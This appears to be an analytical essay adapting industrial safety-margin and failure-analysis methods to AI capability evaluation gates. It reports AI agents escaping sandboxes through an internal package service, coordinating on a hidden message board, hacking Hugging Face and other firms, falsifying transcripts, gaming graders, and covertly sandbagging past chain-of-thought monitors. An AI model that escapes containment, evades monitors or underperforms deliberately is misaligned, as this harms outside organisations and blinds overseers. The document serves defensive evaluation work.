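| Elicitation shortfall | 4.0 |
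| Random error, 2.5 × 1.645 | 4.1 |
| Total | 15.1 |

The multiplier 1.645 covers 95 per cent of a normal distribution on one side, which is enough here because a reading that is too high can't cause a miss. The trip point is about 185, which is 15 points below the limit, or nearly 13 months of progress. The drawback is that a gate set there will also trip on many harmless models.

Some inputs affect the trip point much more than others. If the developer stopped all work on a tripped model, it could drop the 4.7 points and set the trip point at about 190. If the index began to rise twice as fast, the growth allowance would double to 14 points and the trip point would fall to about 178.

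The 95 per cent figure also assumes that the developer knows the spread of its random errors, but it has to estimate this spread from a limited number of runs. To account for this, the NRC guide applies the 95/95 criterion, which requires 95 per cent confidence that the allowance covers 95 per cent of all errors. With only ten runs, the multiplier in standard statistical tables rises from 1.645 to 2.91. The random allowance would grow from 4.1 to 7.3 points, so the developer could reduce the margin by about 3 points by running the evaluation many more times.

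If there is too little data to estimate an error statistically, the ISA standard calls for a bounding value, meaning one large enough to cover the error, with a written justification. An AI developer will often have too little data to estimate its elicitation shortfall this way.

The 200 is the weakest number in the example because real thresholds are written in words, such as "significant help for a novice", and somebody has to decide what score that corresponds to. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that thresholds should be quantitative so that developers know when they are approaching them. Few of the company thresholds it surveys include figures. One that does, from the AI developer Magic, covers a model that cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws by at least a factor of ten. Most of the others use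 terms such as "material uplift", so there is no number to subtract the 15 points from.

A developer with a threshold stated in words can still use the method if it picks a test score at which experts would start to worry, taking the low end of their range. But if experts could reasonably put the limit anywhere between 180 and 220, that disagreement is larger than all four allowances together, and more precise error bars won't reduce it.

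### How large the elicitation gap is

To measure the shortfall, a developer can test one model twice on the same tasks, first with its usual methods and then with the best effort a determined outsider could make. The difference between the two scores is the bias to subtract when setting the trip point.

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues did something close to this in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025). They gave a simulated attacker an AI agent that solves hacking puzzles and only eight hours of computing on one high-end chip. The attacker could use that computing for repeated attempts, better prompts or further training, with no outside help. The agent's success on the InterCode CTF benchmark rose by more than 40 per cent relative to its starting point.

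Results on that benchmark had already shown how much the testing method matters. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev et al., December 2024) reported a score of 95 per cent using ordinary prompting, tools and several attempts, while earlier teams had published scores of 29 and 72 per cent. The teams used different models, so elicitation explains only part of the difference. Even so, anyone who had relied on the 29 per cent score would have badly underestimated what AI agents could soon do on those puzzles.

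Neither result converts into points on a general index, and both come from hacking, where a program can check each answer and an attacker can easily try again. The gap in biology could be smaller or larger. The studies suggest that an elicitation allowance of zero is wrong and that a modest one needs supporting evidence.

The gap also widens after release, so the invented 4-point margin has to cover the techniques that outsiders are likely to find before the model is next tested. It does not cover sandbagging, which could lower a model's score by much more.

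### Buffers and test intervals in real policies

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, included an explicit buffer between its warning level and the level of concern, which it aimed to set at a sixfold increase in effective compute. The policy called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months.

With that sixfold buffer, a model just below the warning level could grow fourfold in effective compute before the next test, leaving a factor of only 1.5 to cover elicitation shortfall, random error and the time to respond. If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, a factor of 1.5 is about ten weeks of progress. The whole buffer is about ten months, compared with 13 months in the invented example.

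Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It promised an "adequate" buffer but didn't say how large. Effective compute could grow sixfold between tests, so the buffer would have to be larger than that just to cover the growth.

| Policy | When to test or report again | Buffer |
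|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Every fourfold increase in effective compute; every three months | Sixfold increase in effective compute |
| Anthropic, version 2.2, 2025 | Fourfold increase, or six months of better elicitation | "Sufficiently far away" from the threshold |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, 2026 | Risk Report every three to six months | No fixed figure; a strong argument that risk is low |
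| OpenAI, 2023 | Every doubling of effective compute | No fixed figure |
| OpenAI, version 2, 2025 | New frontier releases and significant changes | No fixed figure |
| Google DeepMind, version 1.0, 2024 | Every sixfold increase; every three months of fine-tuning progress | "Adequate", no figure |
| Google, version 3.1, 2026 | Before a new model's first external release; again after material gains | Adjustable alert thresholds |
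| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Updated report at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Safety margin required, no figure |

All three companies have dropped their fixed compute intervals, and Anthropic has dropped its sixfold buffer. There is a reasonable case for this. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that compute is an imperfect guide to ability, because better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less of it. The Forum, an industry body, treats compute as a first filter at best. Unlike their replacements, though, the old figures let an outsider check whether a company had followed them.

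*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against risk management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds, was 17 per cent. The paper also found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell whether a change is a sensible revision or a retreat when companies don't publish their reasons.

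The EU's Code of Practice, which AI companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closest to the engineers' list. It calls for safety margins that allow for gains in capability after the assessment, for under-elicitation and for safeguards that work less well than expected. These correspond roughly to drift, bias and an allowance for the final element. The companies choose the size of the margins themselves.

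Google's current framework still includes an early warning. An alert threshold is meant to trigger when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the threshold. It may also update the threshold after an alert if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level.

Moving an alert threshold can be sensible, since the first position was partly a guess. But if a developer raises the threshold each time a new model sets off the alert, the threshold moves steadily closer to the limit. The NRC draft addresses this problem with a limiting setpoint, which bounds where staff may set the instrument, however good their reason for adjusting it. Google could similarly publish the highest score at which it would ever set the alert.

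Under the same draft, engineers should check at each calibration whether the setpoint has moved more than they predicted. The permitted range should cover 95 per cent of the changes expected in a healthy instrument, and engineers should explain any larger change in either direction. The hypothetical developer could check its growth forecast in the same way. It expects a gain of about 2.3 points between tests. If a new model gains 6, either progress has sped up or the test has changed, and the developer should recalculate the trip point before relying on it again.

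### When a model jumps past the buffer

One objection to buffers is that capability may not rise smoothly. A model could score 180 on one test and its successor could have a true ability of 205, with no reading in between. A margin based on average growth would not cover that jump. Stelling and colleagues treat the chance of unexpected dangerous capabilities as a reason to have safety margins, but it is also a reason to doubt that any particular margin is enough.

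The objection is weaker than it looks for a decision about release. Even with a 4-point shortfall, the new model would score about 201 and trip the gate, which is set at 185. The developer would still have the gate's protection, but without an early warning it would have a finished model waiting for safeguards that take four months to build. OpenAI was in a milder version of this position with Astra in August 2026.

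The objection is much stronger for training and internal use, because a model can gain a dangerous ability before anyone has tested it. A developer can reduce this risk by testing partly trained versions whenever effective compute has grown by a set amount. It can also base the drift allowance on the largest jump it has seen between successive models rather than the average jump. If the invented developer had once seen a jump of 8 points, it would replace the 2.3 in its calculation with 8, and the margin would grow to about 21 points.

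A steady index can hide a jump in a single dangerous ability, because the index averages many abilities and may barely move when one of them improves sharply. The developer should therefore look for past jumps in the results for that ability.

Some jumps in capability between tests may still be too large for any margin that a company would accept. If a pipeline could fill the top few metres of a tank in a second, an engineer would restrict the flow rather than lower the float switch. An AI developer can take smaller training steps between tests, or have the next level of safeguards working before a large run begins.

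## How evaluations fail, and in which direction

A safety margin can cover an error only if somebody has estimated how large the error is. Evaluations also go wrong in ways that nobody has estimated or even noticed. For example, a grader may reject correct answers, or the testers may have loaded the wrong model. AI developers can list the ways each part of an evaluation could fail and work out what each failure would do, as engineers do for a shutdown system before it goes into service.

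### Sorting the failures

Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2010), in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, sort failures into dangerous ones, like the jammed float on the petrol tank, and safe ones, like the broken wire. They also classify them by cause and by whether a self-test or an attentive operator would detect them. Random hardware failures, such as a worn-out relay, come from ordinary wear. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design, installation or operation, such as fitting a valve the wrong way round.

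We can ask the same questions about an evaluation failure. Does it cause a miss or a false trip? Does it stay hidden or become apparent? Is it random, varying from run to run, or built in, affecting every run until somebody corrects it?

The answer to the first question depends on both the evaluation and the gate. A crashed run, for example, can cause a miss only if the gate lets untested models proceed by default. The table assumes a gate that holds back untested models and is triggered by high scores.

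| Failure | Error it leads to | Hidden or revealed | Random or built in | What is most likely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run crashes | False trip | Revealed | Usually random | The crash itself |
| Scores vary between runs | Either | Revealed | Random | Repeat runs |
| Weak elicitation | Miss | Hidden | Built in | A second team with stronger methods |
| Refusals marked as wrong answers | Miss | Hidden | Built in | Counting refusals; tasks that must be solved |
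| Impossible task, or grader that rejects right answers | Miss | Hidden | Built in | Reference model; transcript review |
| Leaked answer, or grader that accepts wrong answers | False trip | Hidden | Built in | Transcript review |
| Test data seen in training | False trip, or a miss if people discount the score | Hidden | Built in | New tasks; transcript review |
| Saturated test | False trip at this threshold, miss at the next | Revealed | Built in | Scores near the maximum |
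| Wrong model or settings | Either | Hidden | Built in until corrected | Version check |
| Missing threat model | Miss | Hidden | Built in | Outside experts, or an incident |
| Evaluation awareness | Either | Partly hidden | Built in | Transcript review, in part |
| Sandbagging | Miss | Hidden | Built in | Nothing reliable so far |

Half of these failures are hidden, systematic and likely to cause a miss, which is the worst combination. Repeat runs and error bars don't reveal them because both address only random error.

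Plant engineers have had the same trouble. Under IEC 61508, they are supposed to quantify random hardware failures but deal with systematic ones qualitatively. Manufacturers often predict failure rates that are a tenth or less of those observed in plants, according to Hauge and colleagues, partly because the predictions leave out systematic failures. Hauge and colleagues therefore try to quantify both kinds in their handbook.

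AI developers are a long way from doing that. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is single cases, which can show that a fault occurs and whether it raises or lowers a score, but not how common it is.

### Scores that come out too low

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a clear example of refusals nearly hiding an ability. One of its biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge, and OpenAI treats a score of 80 per cent, the experts' level, as a warning sign. Astra answered 38 questions correctly, scoring 63.33 per cent, well below that level. But it refused or only partly answered 16 of the others. When OpenAI counted those 16 as correct, the score rose to 90 per cent.

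The adjusted figure is deliberately pessimistic, since Astra might have got some of the 16 wrong. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores instead. By that method Astra got 38 out of 44 right, or 86 per cent, still above the line. On OpenAI's three other tests for the same threshold, the adjustment did not change which side of the line Astra fell on. OpenAI treated the model as High capability in biology.

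Developers can also test a "helpful-only" version of a model, which they have not trained to refuse. OpenAI did this when it tested for Critical biological capability. The helpful-only version doesn't always score higher. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein, it scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40. OpenAI reported the higher score, which is a sensible rule because either version may fail to show an ability that the other has.

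Outside testers often have only the public version of a model, with all its safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Vals AI, an independent benchmarking company, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the model refused nearly 100 per cent of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions. A low score under those conditions gives almost no information about the model's ability.

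In an index run by another tester, Artificial Analysis, the system fell back from Fable 5 to the older Claude Opus 4.8 on about 8 per cent of tasks, and the published score blends the two models' results. Most of those tasks were science questions, so the share may be much larger in the subjects that matter for a weapons threshold.

The same kind of mistake can happen inside a company. Nineteen days after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected its results on a set of health benchmarks because it had misconfigured the original runs. Those benchmarks aren't part of the gate, but if OpenAI had made the same mistake in a weapons test, the model would have been in public use for almost three weeks by the time it corrected the results.

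Graders also fail. SEC-Bench Pro tests whether a model can find 183 known flaws in two JavaScript engines. Its public grader could not reliably determine whether an attack worked because of the intended flaw, which capped the scores. OpenAI had already published an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that relied partly on this grader when it reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainer. For Astra, it added an AI agent that audits each attempt.

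A suite can also work perfectly and still omit the danger, because a test may be built only after an incident reveals the need for it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a test for attacks on outside software projects after models had attacked real open-source ones. The test measures conduct rather than ability. It gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went out of bounds and attacked simulated outside projects in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500.

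Developers can sometimes anticipate the gap. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* recommends a separate assessment when a model gains a new kind of ability, such as using a computer, even if the model looks less capable on the usual benchmarks. Experts then have to judge whether the new ability could lead to harm in a way the old tests don't cover.

### Scores that come out too high

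ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. A model gets five attempts at each flaw and partial credit for intermediate steps. Astra scored 100 per cent even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested.

The transcripts showed one reason for caution: Astra earned full credit for a task it had not done. OpenAI gave it a flaw from 2023, which it failed to exploit. Astra then recalled a different flaw, from 2024, and used that one to take control of the program.

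OpenAI therefore built the new set of 20 flaws, all disclosed after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the scores.

| Test set | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 older flaws | 78.5% | 100.0% |
| New set, June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |

The newer flaws may be harder and the scoring may differ, so the fall from 100 to 39 per cent does not measure contamination. The comparison between the two models is more useful. Sol scored nearly four-fifths as much as Astra on the old set but one-seventh as much on the new one, so the old benchmark had made a large jump between generations look small.

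Contamination inflates scores, so it normally causes false trips. It becomes dangerous when people get used to discounting high scores, because they can then easily dismiss a result that should trip the gate by saying the model has seen the answers.

A test can also leak hints about its answers. One of OpenAI's biology evaluations showed the model five candidate proteins and asked which ones would bind to a target. Exactly one would, but this wasn't in the instructions. Reviewers of the transcripts found that some interim versions of the model had inferred it from a variable name containing "single_true". A model that knows this can guess correctly a fifth of the time. OpenAI has retired the test, partly for this reason.

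Saturation is easier to notice, because scores cluster near the maximum. It has also been happening faster. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, published in 2025, gives the example of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks released in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75 per cent on its questions about fixing laboratory instructions, close to human experts' 79 per cent. In 2026, OpenAI retired two cybersecurity tests because models had saturated them, and was considering retiring two biology tests.

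A saturated test flags every model as having reached the threshold the developer designed it for. It can also contribute to missing a model that has reached the next threshold up, because a model that can just achieve the maximum score gets the same result as one that is far more capable.

### How often models recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell a test from real use. The study showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each, chosen to suit the model. The score is an AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

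The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big companies did better than its predecessors. Scores also depended on wording, and using a fixed set of questions lowered some of them by up to 0.08. Tests of evaluation awareness can therefore suffer from weak elicitation like any other test.

These figures measure what models can do when asked. Other researchers count how often a model mentions the possibility unprompted in its written reasoning. *SayDo* (2026) did this for models controlling simulated robots in hazardous tasks. Apollo Research produced such figures for Astra when it tested it for deception, and OpenAI did so when it replayed 54,218 of its own past coding tasks with new models.

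| Setting | Share of runs in which the model voiced awareness |
|---|---|
| Apollo's tests, Astra at maximum effort | 50.6% |
| Apollo's tests, Astra at very high effort | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 at very high effort | 27.7% |
| *SayDo*, single-turn tasks | 19% |
| *SayDo*, step-by-step robot control | 6% |
| Replayed coding tasks, Astra | 9.6% |
| Replayed coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
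| The original coding tasks, various models | 0.76% |

The rates depend heavily on the setting and the model, and most of the *SayDo* cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The rates are also lower bounds. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found an extremely low rate in its tests but warns that a model may be aware of being tested without writing it down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) supports that warning. In all six models it studied, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones from the model's internal activity, with an AUROC above 0.7.

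It is less clear that awareness changes what models do. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39 per cent of the others. The two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. But the tasks that arouse suspicion may differ from the rest in other ways. In at least one episode, the model concluded that it was in a simulation and took the unsafe action anyway. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment from the same year in which stated awareness had little effect on behaviour. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness far more often than earlier models, with only modest effects so far.

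Nearly all of this evidence concerns models' behavior rather than their capabilities. In a capability test, a model's awareness that it is being tested does not by itself distort the result. It leads to a miss if the model then underperforms, and to a false trip if the model uses its knowledge of the test to cheat.

Developers have already lost some of their evidence because of evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model so often stated that it was being tested. Apollo did report on Astra but said the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. A gate should treat both results as invalid tests rather than passes.

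### How often anyone would catch sandbagging

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its monitoring had found no instances of sandbagging by Claude Mythos 5.1. This is reassuring only if the monitoring would have detected any sandbagging that occurred.

OpenAI tested whether its monitors could catch sandbagging by instructing Astra to underperform. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its chain of thought flagged fewer than 11 per cent of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong. The same monitor caught nearly 100 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a software engineering test, it caught none of Astra's sandbagging. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which also covers the model's actions, caught close to none on the knowledge test and 2.1 per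 cent on the engineering test.

These rates are per question or task, so a model that underperformed on hundreds of questions would give a monitor many chances to catch it, but that helps little when the rate is close to zero. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

Suppose the invented developer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its new model is sandbagging, and its monitoring would catch one such model in ten. If the monitoring finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 4.5 per cent. If the monitoring would catch nine in ten, the chance would fall to about 0.5 per cent. Anthropic's monitors may be better than OpenAI's, but without a detection rate, nobody outside the company can tell how much Anthropic's clean result reduces the chance of sandbagging.

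Human investigators have struggled as well. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest between two teams of researchers. The red team trained some of five models to underperform on certain tests, and the blue team had to work out which ones. After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified one model correctly, having missed one sandbagging model and accused all three honest ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right.

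Training was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored every sandbagging model to full performance. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been holding back. For a gate, removing sandbagging matters more, because the developer needs to know what the model can do but doesn't need to know why it did worse before.

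Taylor and colleagues acknowledge limits to these findings. The red team trained its models to underperform, and a model that developed the habit on its own might be easier or harder to fix. The tests all had clear right answers. The study used only a handful of models and one blue team, which is too few to estimate a detection rate reliably.

### Running checks

Many instruments in industrial plants test themselves continuously and report a lost signal or an impossible reading. Engineers call the share of faults these self-tests catch "diagnostic coverage". An evaluation suite can similarly include self-tests that run with every evaluation.

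A reference model is an old model whose score the developer already knows. The testers rerun it alongside each new model, and if its score has moved, something in the suite has changed. The invented developer's reference model scores 172 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points per run, and the suite fails the check if a reading is more than 5 points from that average. A healthy suite will fail the check about 4.6 per cent of the time. At six models a year, that means one false alarm every four years or slightly less, on average.

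If a software update lowers every score by 8 points, this check has an 88 per cent chance of catching it. For a 4-point drop, which is as large as the developer's allowance for weak elicitation, the chance is only 34 per cent. Averaging four runs and halving the limit to 2.5 points raises the chance of catching a 4-point drop to 88 per cent, if the errors are independent.

Must-solve tasks are ones that every recent model has solved. If a new model fails them, the likely causes are a refusal, a broken tool or deliberate underperformance, and none of these is a reason to clear the model. The same reasoning applies to a whole test. Astra scored 0.0 per cent on the protein-binding test, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6 per cent. OpenAI did not base its decision on that test, but nobody should rely on a result like this until it has been explained.

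Version checks compare a digital fingerprint of the tested model with that of the model due for release, and record which model produced each answer. That record would immediately show the Fable 5 fallbacks. Transcript review takes more work, because people or other AI models have to read the model's transcripts as well as its scores. This review revealed the leaked protein answer and the exploit that Astra had recalled from training.

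The response to a failed check matters as much as the check itself. Hauge and colleagues distinguish detected faults that shut the plant down from those that only raise an alarm for an operator to act on. At an AI company, the alarm would be a note in the evaluation report, which people close to a launch date can explain away. A failed check should therefore count as an invalid test and trip the gate.

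Suppose the invented developer's suite develops a new hidden fault that could cause a miss once every five years, and a yearly audit finds it. By the formula λT/2, such faults add 0.1 to the gate's probability of failure on demand. If running checks catch 60 per cent of them immediately, they add only 0.04. The formula covers only faults that appear over time. A fault present from the first day that neither the checks nor the audit can find affects every demand.

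Most running checks test the suite rather than the new model's reaction to it. The reference model does not refuse the same questions as the new one, has not seen the same training data and is not sandbagging. Hauge and colleagues describe a valve that closes in every routine test but is too weak to close against the pressure of an emergency. They add a separate term to their calculation for such failures because routine testing cannot reveal them. A developer should also include a separate term for sandbagging and missing threat models, instead of assuming that a suite is sound because it passes its checks. Planting faults in the suite can show how well the checks detect faults, but only the kinds that somebody thinks to plant.

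### Can a test show that a model lacks an ability?

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, December 2024) argues that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on a model's capabilities. Completing a task shows that a model has the ability, but a failure may be due to the testers using the wrong prompts, tools or training, and nobody has a principled way to tell when testers have drawn out everything the model can do.

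Their main example was a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited a common kind of software flaw in 5 per cent of cases. With better tools from other researchers, the same model succeeded in 71 per cent of cases at the first attempt and 100 per cent with several attempts. They added that a model that can do parts of a dangerous task may pick up the missing parts from information supplied during use.

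The argument is weaker for misuse than for a misaligned model acting by itself. For misuse, testers only have to be better than attackers at getting results from the model. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle, especially if testers can use versions of the model and training methods that attackers can't get. But a misaligned model might use abilities that no human tester had managed to draw out. They doubt that further training would solve this, because testers can't write demonstrations of skills that people don't have.

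Developers now accept much of the argument. OpenAI describes its results for Astra as a lower bound on the model's potential capabilities. But it still relied on failed attempts when it concluded that Astra did not need Critical safeguards for biology, because the model stayed below the line on all four of OpenAI's new tests. OpenAI set those lines with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts and acknowledges that they are preliminary.

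In the 2025 Transformer article, Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at Redwood Research, predicted that arguments from inability would fail within about a year, and that developers would then have to show that their safeguards could contain a dangerous model. This has happened in cybersecurity, where OpenAI found that Astra had the dangerous ability and released it on the basis of its safeguards. For the most serious biological threshold, OpenAI still argues from inability.

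The auditing game run by Taylor and colleagues is the best evidence that Barnett and Thiergart were too pessimistic about training. In the game, training on one example restored the hidden performance every time. But the researchers knew the right answers to the test questions, so the result doesn't cover the case that worried Barnett and Thiergart most, in which a model has skills that its testers lack.

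Nobody can prove that a model lacks an ability, but a serious failed attempt to elicit it is evidence about attackers with less skill, time and access than the testers. When a model passes, the invented developer should therefore record who tested it, what time and access they had, and what they failed to achieve. For example, it could record that five specialists, with four weeks and permission to retrain the model, could not get its score above 185. The record should make no claim about a better-equipped attacker, or about what the model might do unprompted.

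## Testing a dangerous model without causing the harm

Five specialists with four weeks and permission to retrain a model may bring out more of its ability than an attacker could. They will then have a very capable model running without its usual safeguards, before anyone has decided whether it is safe to release. This matters little in a multiple-choice biology test, where the model can only answer questions, but it matters more in a hacking test, which gives the model tools, a target and an instruction to break in.

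A gate placed only at release comes too late to prevent harm during testing. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for a model with Critical capability, but the company normally learns that a model is Critical by testing it. In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during such tests.

Plants face the same problem when they test a shutdown system without stopping production. To test the float switch while petrol is flowing into the tank, a technician disconnects the switch from the valve, so that lifting the float doesn't interrupt the delivery. If the level rises too far during the test, the valve will stay open. IEC 61511 therefore requires substitute protection while the system is out of action. For example, an operator can stand by the tank and watch the level, ready to close a hand valve. The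 operator has to be there before the technician disconnects the switch, and the test stops if the operator leaves.

### The Hugging Face incident

ExploitGym has 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it in July 2026 without its product safeguards, because they would have blocked the ability it wanted to measure. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and had no direct internet access. But they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and had internet access itself.

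OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents used previously unknown flaws in the package service to escape containment. They also used the service as a message board, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. They then broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers, and took credentials and some internal data. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a release gate would never have applied to it.

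OpenAI had several warnings, which its technical report on the incident sets out.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet during training |
| 27 June | A security alert leads to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of the package service, and shut it down |
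| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the evaluation |

The repairs closed the routes OpenAI knew about, but the agents found others. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the message board was.

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour partly to the test itself. The set included 198 tasks that no model had solved, some of which may be impossible. These made up 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and training had sometimes rewarded them for similar cheating. Most had already obtained the right answer improperly, but they believed that the grader would check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check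 this, so they gained nothing from the break-in.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, and concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and checking the company's own report or its planned fixes was outside their scope. The evidence on the agents' motives is therefore stronger than the evidence on whether the fixes will work.

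### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported the first results on 30 July. The company found a fourth incident in August, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

An outside partner, the testing company Irregular, had built all four evaluations. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the models did not have to break out of anything to reach the internet.

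| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet analysed in depth by September |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed | Maintained that it was in a simulation and continued |
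| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Eventually stopped |

The last model may have stopped by luck. When Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the transcript, it usually kept attacking.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In its September assessment, it said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. It found two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and recklessness in pursuing the task. In reruns with clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. But Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, so a developer can fix the test environment before working out a model's motives.

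An open connection is a hidden fault because nothing looks wrong until a model uses it. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, and Anthropic found it seven months later. When Anthropic reported the first three incidents, it had made contact with two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Rare failures matter when there are this many runs. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs, or about one in 23,500. If the invented developer ran each of its six yearly models 20,000 times, the same rate would give about five harmful runs a year. This estimate is rough because four of the six harmful runs came from one evaluation and the rate depends on how many environments are faulty.

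Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations while it added more layers. A new classifier looks for attempts to escape, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger sandboxes and set rules for partners that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards.

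One of those rules is that partners should instruct a model not to use the internet, rather than tell it that it has no access. If the connection is open by mistake, a model told it has no access may treat real systems as simulated, whereas an instruction not to use the internet still applies. In the AISI test of Astra described earlier, ruling out internet access in the instructions nearly eliminated the attacks on outside projects.

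Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular when one of Meta's models hacked another company, Reuters (2026) reported. Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in a test run by Irregular, according to a press report quoted by Willison (2026). By contrast, METR (2026) said in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

### A preliminary gate

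A developer can address this gap by adding a gate before the first test that gives a new model tools. The test may begin only if its environment could contain the model at the highest level of capability it might plausibly have. The gate should also cover training runs with tools, and research models that the developer will never release.

The developer has to set the level of containment from a forecast, because the model could escape during the test, before there is a result. The forecast should err on the high side. Suppose the invented developer thinks a model scoring 190 on its index could break out of the ordinary sandbox. Its last model scored 176, and average growth would put the next one at about 178. But the old score may be 4 points low because of weak elicitation and another 4.1 because of random error, and the largest past jump between models was 8 points. Adding all three to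 176 gives about 192, so the developer should use its stronger sandbox from the start.

The figure of 190 is itself a guess about what a model can escape from. A developer that can't defend such a figure should use its strongest containment for every test of hacking ability.

The checks below are based on Anthropic's rules for partners and on what went wrong at both companies. If any check fails beforehand, the test does not start.

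| Check | How to make it | If it fails during a run |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation, confirmed from outside | Someone who did not build the environment tries to connect out of it and watches the traffic from a separate machine | Cut the connection and stop all runs |
| No route through shared services | List every service the model can reach, and everything those services can reach | Disconnect the service and stop all runs |
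| Monitoring live | Make a harmless forbidden action and see whether the monitor blocks it | Stop the run when the monitor's signal stops |
| Someone able to stop the run | The person on duty stops a practice run | Stop the run if nobody answers an alert by the deadline |
| Clear limits and a way to quit | Check that the instructions state the limits, that the task has a solution and that the model can give up | Withdraw the task |

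The outside check matters because a model may interfere with the evidence inside its own environment. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined from the Hugging Face incident. Even a good check can miss something, as OpenAI's did when it tested and validated its sandbox before July, so the developer also needs live monitoring and someone ready to stop the run.

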